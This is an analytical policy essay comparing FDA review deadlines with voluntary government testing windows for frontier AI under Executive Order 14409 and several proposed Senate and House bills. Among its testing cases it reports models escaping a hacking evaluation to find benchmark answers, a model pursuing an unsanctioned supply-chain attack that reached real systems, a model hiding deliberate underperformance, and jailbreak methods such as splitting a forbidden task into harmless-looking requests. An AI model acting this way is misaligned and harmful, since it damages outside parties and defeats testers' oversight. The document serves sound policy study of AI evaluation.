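# Statutory review clocks as a model for pre-deployment testing of frontier AI

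## What is a review clock, and why compare it with AI testing?

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first send its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews it against a published timetable. The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within 10 months of the filing date, which is 60 days after the application arrives. The United States has no equivalent application for powerful new AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, developers may choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive them.

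The FDA's 10 months are a review clock, a fixed period under a law or a formal commitment in which a regulator is to finish a review. The 30 days are a testing window, a period before release in which outside testers have access to an AI model. The regulator owes the company an answer when a review clock runs out, but the government owes the developer nothing when the testing window closes, and the developer can release the model.

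Even so, both arrangements give a government office limited time to examine a product that its maker understands far better and wants to sell soon. Drug reviewers have worked to deadlines for more than thirty years, while the rules for AI are still new and partly secret. The White House finalised its framework under the order in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

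### The five parts of a clock

Clocks differ a lot between industries, but five questions are enough to describe any of them.

1. What starts it? Usually the regulator has to receive an application and accept it as complete enough to review. A sloppy file may never start the clock.
2. How long does it run? The regulator may promise to finish every review in that time or, like the FDA, only a set share of them.
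3. What pauses or extends it? A clock pause is time that does not count against the regulator, usually while the applicant answers questions. An extension moves the end date.
4. Who pays for the work? The money comes from taxes, from a user fee (a charge on the regulated company that pays for its regulator's reviewers) or from both.
5. What is the default rule? If the period ends with no decision, the product may go ahead, it may have to wait, or the regulator may pay a penalty.

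Suppose the FDA receives an application for a new heart drug on 3 February 2025. It has 60 days to decide whether the file is fit to review, so the 10 months begin on 4 April 2025. The goal date, by which the FDA has promised to act, is 4 February 2026. *User Fee Goal Dates*, from Citeline, a trade publisher that tracks pending decisions, counts the same review as 12 months from receipt, so a review may be described as taking either 10 or 12 months. If the drug had qualified for priority review, a faster track for significant improvements in treating serious conditions, the goal date would have been four months earlier, on 4 October 2025. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists that track among the features that determine the FDA's review time goals.

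The company pays a user fee with its application. In December 2025 the reviewers ask about some odd liver results, but their question does not stop the clock. On 12 January 2026 the company sends a large new analysis. The FDA may add three months for a major amendment of this kind, and it does, moving the goal date to 4 May 2026.

Suppose 4 May passes and the FDA has sent no decision. The drug stays off the market, because by default a new drug must wait for approval. The late review counts against the FDA's 90% goal. On 15 June the FDA replies with a letter listing the faults the company must fix. The company sends in a revised application on 1 September 2026. Resubmissions with significant new data have a six-month goal, so the next goal date is 1 March 2027. By then more than two years will have passed since the first application arrived, and the FDA will have missed one deadline, by six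 weeks.

So a clock's stated length can be a poor guide to how long a company waits. Of the five parts, Executive Order 14409 gives a number only for this length, and that number is a maximum. The public text has no rules for extensions, fees or unfinished reviews.

### What AI testers look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Newer models usually overtake it within about a year. The order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

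Testers run evaluations, in which they give a model a set of tasks and score how it does. To test hacking ability, they might ask the model to find an unknown flaw in software and then write code that exploits it. For biological or chemical weapons, they want to know whether the model gives useful help to someone who could not otherwise make one. Companies run such tests too, but part of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is secret. The British government gave this as a reason for having its own testers, arguing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security.

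A second job is to test the safeguards around a model. Developers often release a model with filters that block dangerous requests, and users look for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that the filters miss it. Developers can also release the same model with different safeguards. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described this arrangement and promised designated government partners early access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards. Testers who see only the model without its safeguards can learn what it could do if misused, but not how easily an ordinary user could get it to do those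 things.

Testers also look for behaviour that a model's makers did not intend. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the models had exploited an unknown flaw in the test setup, reached the internet and searched for the benchmark's answers. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, had its own incident, and in October 2026 it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems rely on). This kind of behaviour is probably harder to test for on a deadline than hacking skill, because testers can write hacking tasks in advance but cannot list every unwanted thing a model might do when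 it has a long task and some freedom.

The 30-day AI testing window and the 10-month FDA review cover different work, so the gap between them does not by itself prove that the AI window is too short. FDA reviewers mostly read results from trials that the company ran before it applied, and those trials often take years. AI testers have to run many of their own experiments inside the window.

### Who the testers are

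The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. By November 2026 it had a third name, given on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most documents still use CAISI. NIST describes the center's task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency handles classified work on hacking ability, and its director decides under the order which models count as covered.

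CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements had by then been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI is small for the job, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Associated Press found in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The same report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

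The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The government set it up after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started work that April. The OECD calls it the first government-backed AI safety body in the world and the model for similar institutes in countries including the United States, Japan and Canada. AISI designs and runs evaluations of potentially dangerous capabilities. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe AI systems are. This is a research purpose rather than a regulatory one.

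### Three powers

A government body that can test a product cannot necessarily stop its release, though people often speak of "government testing" as if it could. Three separate powers are involved. Access to test lets officials examine the product, or the evidence about it, before its public release. Authority to demand changes lets them require the company to fix what they find. Approval power gives the regulator legal authority to keep the product off the market until it agrees to the release.

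| Body | Access to test | Authority to demand changes | Approval power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drugs | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes |
| FDA, medical devices | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes for the riskiest devices; many others need a lighter "clearance"; most low-risk ones are exempt |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactors | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes, through licences |
| CAISI | By agreement with the developer | No | No |
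| AISI | By agreement with the developer | No | No |

Regulators of drugs, devices and reactors get most of their leverage from the power to refuse approval, so they rarely need to order anything. The regulator lists what is missing, as in the invented case above, and the company either supplies it or goes without approval. This power is also why companies care about review clocks and why a missed goal date hurts an applicant so much. Where testers have no approval power, a deadline instead marks the end of their access.

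The AI testers have only access to the models, which developers grant voluntarily. Under its own terms, the section on frontier models in Executive Order 14409 must not be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. CAISI's findings can still lead a developer to change a model, but the developer decides whether to do so.

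The US government did block an AI model in 2026, but it used export controls. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, and Anthropic restored access the next day. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards during this period and, by Anthropic's account, judged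 them extraordinarily strong.

This came close to approval power in its effect, but the legal basis was much weaker. Export controls govern what reaches foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented and pointed out that the department had told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter. Unlike a review clock, the process began after release, without an application, and had no published end date. The letter was private, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that such one-off orders leave industry and the public uninformed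 about the threat.

Officials can also get a delay by asking for one. On 26 June a second developer, which Mayer Brown's lawyers did not name, released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, although the order did not require it to agree. The developer described this as a short-term step.

Britain had announced no mandatory testing by August 2026, though Parliament heard in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. AISI was already getting early access to recent models without legislation. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when harms come to light, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap,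 says top research group* (2026). The power to compel testing would turn the kind of early access AISI has into a legal right. The power to set release conditions would go further, because the regulator could hold a model back until the developer met them.

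## How much time do government testers get with AI models now?

CAISI and AISI have no legal right to any time with a new model, so how long they can test it depends on what each developer agrees to. Outside testers, both public and private, have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days, with some getting less than a week. The length of access is often not published, which makes it hard to judge how much weight to give a test that finds no problems.

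METR, a private research nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. AISI reportedly had no access to the model before release. Later in September, the White House asked developers to let US agencies test new models before AISI did.

### What the agreements give

CAISI's agreements with developers are memoranda of understanding, which usually record what two sides intend to do without binding them as a contract would. The first two date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing in every major US developer of frontier models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

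The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before its public release and keep studying it afterwards. NIST said in May that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes refusals less likely to hide what a model can do. Staff from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

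By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. But the total covers work both before and after release, and NIST's announcement does not list the models, the days spent on each or the results. It also gives no minimum period of access and no deadline for CAISI to report back to a developer. CAISI therefore has a promise of access, but in practice the length is left to negotiation.

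The promise also depends on CAISI, which has no permanent legal standing. In spring 2026, CAISI lost a newly appointed director, Collin Burns, after four days. SecureWorld reported that White House officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, a company whose models CAISI tests.

Some evidence suggests that the testing leads to fixes. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that people could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already done a review, or by swapping some characters for others. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses. SecureWorld argued that CAISI should be judged by whether its assessments change what developers release and how they release it, more than by the number of models it evaluates. That standard seems right to me, but outsiders can rarely apply it because they would need to know what the testers found and when.

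In 2026 AISI tested at least three Anthropic models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It tested Claude Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards switched off.

### What METR did with ten business days

METR's task was to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Its findings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic gave METR access to the model through an API, which let METR's own software send it tasks, and showed METR the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked.

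METR used the ten days for a small number of tests:

- In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report on it.
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
- LMCA tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Anthropic's earlier models on the speedrun, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 stayed below expert level on the other two tests, which need the most judgement.

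Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR called its assessment preliminary and said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting multiple weeks. A two-week window is too short to watch a model work through a project of that length, so METR had to rely on shorter tasks and on what Anthropic told it.

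Three security firms tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours, or roughly nine working days for one person, and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was ordinary patching, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, always with help from a second, weaker model, and Anthropic expected weaker models could do about as well unaided.

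Anthropic may well be right about that. But the developer decided whether the outside testers' findings counted as failures, and a longer window would not have changed this.

### Early versions and final versions

A model can keep changing until its release, so testers with early access may be examining a weaker version than the one released. This happened to AISI with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 for a group of security partners under the name Project Glasswing.

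AISI first reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, described a substantial gap between that version and the final one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explained that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, which led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was nothing special. However, the partners had received a much stronger model.

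AISI published results for a newer version on 13 May, about five weeks after the launch. It tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used to see whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. The model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed the second range before.

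Developers therefore face a trade-off in when to give testers access. Testers who start early get more days but may have to repeat their work, while those who wait for the final version may have very little time before release. The number of days is not very informative without the version tested.

### Nine cases

| Model | Tester | Testing and access | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
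| Earlier Anthropic model or models | CAISI | Attempts to get past safeguards | Two techniques worked | Anthropic patched the weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Hacking tests on an early version | Much weaker than the version partners received | AISI tested a newer version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | 10 attempts at each of two cyber ranges, on a newer version | Completed them 6 and 3 times | AISI published five weeks after launch |
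| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | 43 runs of a hacking challenge, hacking safeguards off | Unsanctioned actions in 9 runs | AISI changed its internet policy; Anthropic paused some outside tests |
| Claude Fable 5 | CAISI | Tests of the released safeguards and their replacement | "Extraordinarily strong", by Anthropic's account | Anthropic restored public access |
| Claude Opus 5 | AISI | Cyber range tests | Anthropic placed its hacking ability between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Safeguards like Fable 5's, with one looser rule |
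| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days of API access, with visible reasoning | Probably unable to automate research projects of several weeks | Anthropic judged the model below its own threshold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours of attempts to defeat safeguards | 11 possible breaks, no universal one | Anthropic judged that its policy allowed the requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | No access before release | None | Anthropic released the model |

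Only METR's row includes a period of access. The 74 hours and the 43 runs measure effort, and a tester could fit either into a few days or spread it over a month. A clean result after three days is much weaker evidence than one after thirty, so outsiders can learn less from the other rows without the access periods. All nine cases involve a single developer, Anthropic, so they are a poor sample of the industry.

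CAISI spent at most 18 days testing Fable 5's new safeguards, because it did so during the June 2026 suspension, which lasted 18 days from the government's letter to the lifting of controls. This testing also came after the model's public release, and the developer had an obvious reason to cooperate because every day of the suspension kept customers from using the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly the need for testing can arise. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. After the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, the company came to think Astra might reach this level. It released the model on 3 September, six weeks after the disclosure.

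OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company later corrected its scores on a health benchmark, on 22 September, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also reports that Astra could avoid detection when told to underperform on purpose in a test. For an outside tester with only a few days, a low score on a dangerous skill is therefore not enough to show that the model lacks it.

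### Running tests and reading them

Computers can run many tests at once. ExploitGym, a benchmark that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, has 869 real software vulnerabilities and allows up to six hours per attempt. Six-hour attempts at all 869 would take 217 days one after another, but with enough computing power they could run in parallel and finish within a day.

Understanding the results takes much longer, as AISI's test of Mythos 5 showed. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

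AISI published its report on the incident on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's release. Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour in those runs came out 80 days later, on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Most test runs need far less study, but no testing window now on offer would have been long enough for this investigation.

### The dispute over who tests first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI's incident report, and AISI had no access before the release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model while giving access to similar US organisations. The decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

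The reason is unclear. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations too, yet AISI could still test it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted. Anthropic had also paused some outside hacking tests after the AISI incident, which could explain part of the decision, since AISI's work on Mythos 5 was a hacking test and METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was not. But the pause would not explain why similar American testers got access, if the Financial Times was right that they did.

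By 25 September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second Anthropic model withheld from AISI within a month.

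The administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, and American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House. Neither company nor the president's representatives immediately answered Reuters' request for comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

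The reversal allows developers to share their models with AISI but does not require it. Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's testing in the system card. If Anthropic waited for the reversal before sharing the model, AISI had it for at most about four weeks before release.

### One after the other, or at the same time

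Suppose a developer offers 20 business days of access before release. Each testing body needs three days at the start to connect its software and check that its tests run properly, and three days at the end to write up its findings. If two bodies work at the same time, each has 14 days for testing. If they take turns of 10 days each, each has four. Halving each body's access cuts its testing time by about 70%, because setup and write-up still take six days.

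The second body to test also bears the risk of delay. If the first takes 13 days instead of 10, the second has seven left, and only one of those is for testing. Anything it finds will reach the developer just before the planned release, when a fix is hardest to make. The developer could postpone the release to give the second tester more time, but under a voluntary arrangement it has little reason to. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days, so a full American review could use up all the time a developer was willing to give.

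The American argument for testing first has some merit. Testers often receive models without safeguards, and a model that can find unknown flaws could be used against US networks before anyone has fixed them. AISI's own test of Mythos 5 had also reached real systems. Going second has practical benefits too. The second tester will probably see a version closer to the final product, and can build on the first tester's results if the US shares them, though some may be classified.

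A developer could avoid much of the loss by splitting the work. US agencies could begin with hacking ability, where the security concern is greatest, while AISI tests the safeguards and looks for unwanted behaviour. AISI would start its hacking tests once those agencies had dealt with the most urgent flaws. Those tests would still start late, but AISI would have the full 20 days for the rest of its work.

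## What testing windows have been ordered or proposed for AI?

The United States has one official testing window for AI, the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, and it is voluntary for developers. Several proposals in Congress would require outside testing. Two of them, both bills from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, set windows of 21 and 45 days. The rest rely more on other tools, such as the power to block a model, outside audits or continuous testing.

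### Executive Order 14409: up to 30 days

A developer that wants to use the order's window first asks the government whether the model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified benchmarks and after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

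Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register, the window ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply. Summaries of the order often blur these terms. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes access up to 30 days before "planned release", and the Congressional Research Service writes of "a window of 30 days".

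The order's public text sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. A developer that asks late could therefore spend part of its testing window waiting for the decision. The order also doesn't cover a model that gives real help with biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking, although CAISI tests for both capabilities.

The government can use early access for more than testing. The order also set up a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, agencies can use the window to fix their own systems before anyone else has the model. This makes it harder to say whether 30 days is long enough, because evaluating a model and patching the flaws it finds can take very different amounts of time.

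Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the framework that would fill in the order's details. On 4 August Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the order. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) criticized opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk and said basic questions about how the order would work were unanswered. The White House finished the framework that month but kept it unpublished into September. The order alone does not specify what a developer must hand over, who sees the results or whether the developer gets a written answer.

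According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work. Participation also requires staff time from companies, and the Service warned that it could expose them to more probing questions about a model's design, training data and earlier safety test results.

The order's bar on mandatory licensing does not take away powers that officials have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. King & Spalding thinks the executive branch could still impose some form of review before launch. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to hold agencies to the 30-day limit, but it could stop cooperating.

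### Warner's S.5061: 21 days and the model's weights

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), a U.S. Senate bill, would replace the invitation with a requirement. Providers would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. That access would include the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the files and software needed to run it.

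Giving the NSA a model's weights would go much further than the API access METR had to Mythos 5.1. With enough computing power, the NSA could test the model privately on its own machines, without the developer's involvement or the filters placed around a public version. It would also hold a copy of one of the developer's most valuable assets. The Congressional Research Service has already warned that the milder executive order could attract malicious actors by gathering sensitive model details in federal systems.

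Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, and the bill does little to ensure the NSA has it. The bill directs the agency to use, as far as practicable, the infrastructure provided under a section of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. If the NSA had to find and configure computers for each new model, it could use up several of its 21 days before running the first test.

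#### Which models it covers

The bill covers any model, or system of models, that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It also covers a model that "could be modified" to perform at that level. The definition is public, unlike the threshold under the executive order, and covers biological as well as hacking risks. But it is vague. Many models that are harmless as released could probably become more dangerous with further training, and the bill does not define "provider", so it is unclear whether a company that modifies and resells someone else's model would count.

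An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop a process for deciding which capabilities are serious enough. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, along with outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

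The board would have up to 120 days after enactment to hold its first meeting, and its evaluation process has no deadline. The duty to give the NSA access has no later start date, so developers might at first have to decide for themselves whether their models were covered, and could be fined if they guessed wrong.

#### What happens during and after the 21 days

The NSA would share the window with other users. The bill would create a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could check how a new model affects their systems before its release. Independent researchers could use it too, with limits on what they publish. Private users would get a subsidy, and other federal agencies would pay for their own use. A power company, for example, could learn before release that a new model can break into its control software. Such warnings may be the bill's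 most practical benefit. However, each additional user would add setup and support work that has to fit into the same three weeks.

At the end, the NSA would share "voluntary security guidance" with the developer. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not require developers to get government approval before release or to fix any problems. A developer that gave access on time could release the model on schedule and ignore the guidance, or release it before the guidance arrived.

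Developers that missed the 21-day deadline would face a fine, enforced by the Attorney General, of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. A developer that skipped the window and kept its model on sale for three weeks would owe at least $2.1 million, which is little for the largest AI companies.

Under the bill, the Attorney General would also have to notify a company before starting a case and give it seven calendar days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company that did both would probably avoid the fine, even for the days before the notice. The main harm to the company would be having to take the model away from its customers, as Anthropic had to do in June.

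Developers would also have to register each frontier model with NIST before release. The registry would include procedures for a company to attest that it submitted the model to the NSA's test-bed and to contest the need to register. The attestation would show that the NSA had received the model, but not how thoroughly the NSA had tested it.

### The AI Safety Board bill: 45 days

On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives the bill's title as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill did not yet have a number.

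The bill that Cruz blocked is separate from S.5061, though Warner sponsors both and each would create a new AI board within the Commerce Department. Under S.5061, the Risk Board would write evaluation methods and best practices, while the NSA would receive the models. Under the blocked bill, an AI Safety Board would receive them. Developers would have to give that board access at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

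The Safety Board could also set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Of the three powers described earlier, the government would then have access to test and some authority to demand changes. Roll Call mentions no power to delay a model's release until the board approves it.

The bill would also require developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. S.5061 would instead set up a way for companies and researchers to report incidents voluntarily. Reporting deadlines give testers a way to learn what they missed, but do not lengthen the testing window.

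Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible". Cruz argued that it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, answered the case for self-regulation by asking whether companies heading towards the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of shareholder profit.

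Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections. If Congress passed both of his bills as they stand, the Safety Board could start testing 45 days before a release and the NSA 21 days before, or sooner if the developer gave it earlier access. The two agencies could test at the same time, so neither would lose testing time waiting for the other to finish.

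### Proposals without a fixed window

#### Mandatory testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S.2938 in September 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to test the most advanced models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The 90 days mentioned in summaries of the bill are the department's deadline for setting up the testing programme after the law took effect, not a limit on how long it could spend testing a model.

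Fines under S.2938 start at $1,000,000 a day, ten times the minimum in S.5061, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Mandatory testing with no time limit can work much like approval power, since a developer cannot sell the model until testing ends and cannot predict when it will. Of all these proposals, S.2938 would probably benefit the most from a review clock.

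Hawley still supported mandatory testing a year later, writing in *The Washington Post* on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill that models should go through it for national security reasons. Some developers have backed a lighter requirement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release. Outsiders could then check a company's account of its tests, but they would get no time to test the model themselves.

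#### A power to block releases

Cruz has been working on his own bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block certain models.

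Under the draft Senate bill, a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would apply only to the most advanced models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. When Cruz objected to Warner's bill two weeks later, he said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He may have meant the courts, though he could also have meant independent experts.

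FDA approval requires the company to make its case, whereas a power to block lets a model go ahead unless officials act, so officials have to find the problem and move quickly. To block a model before release, they would need advance notice and enough time with it to gather evidence that could hold up in court. The reported terms include no testing window, though Klobuchar said that any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

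Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators have also considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is closer to drug review than anything in Warner's bills, because the company would supply evidence and the government would judge it. If the evidence were good, officials could review a model faster than if they had to start their own experiments from scratch, but they would depend heavily on the developer's choice of tests.

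#### Outside verifiers and emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 22 July 2026, would bring in private organisations to assess frontier models and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A present or impending catastrophic risk would be grounds for an emergency order and for compulsory referral of the model to an outside verifier.

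The FRONTIER Act has a clearer standard than any of the proposals with a testing window. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifiers would assess whether a developer had reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators similarly weigh a treatment's benefits against its side effects. The comparison is much harder for a frontier model, which has thousands of uses and whose worst outcomes may be very unlikely but enormous. Even so, a tester with such a standard knows what its report must determine, whereas S.5061 requires the NSA only to share "relevant" guidance.

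The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model may first do this after months of use, so a testing window could easily miss it. An emergency referral could still catch it because it does not depend on a release date.

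#### Continuous testing

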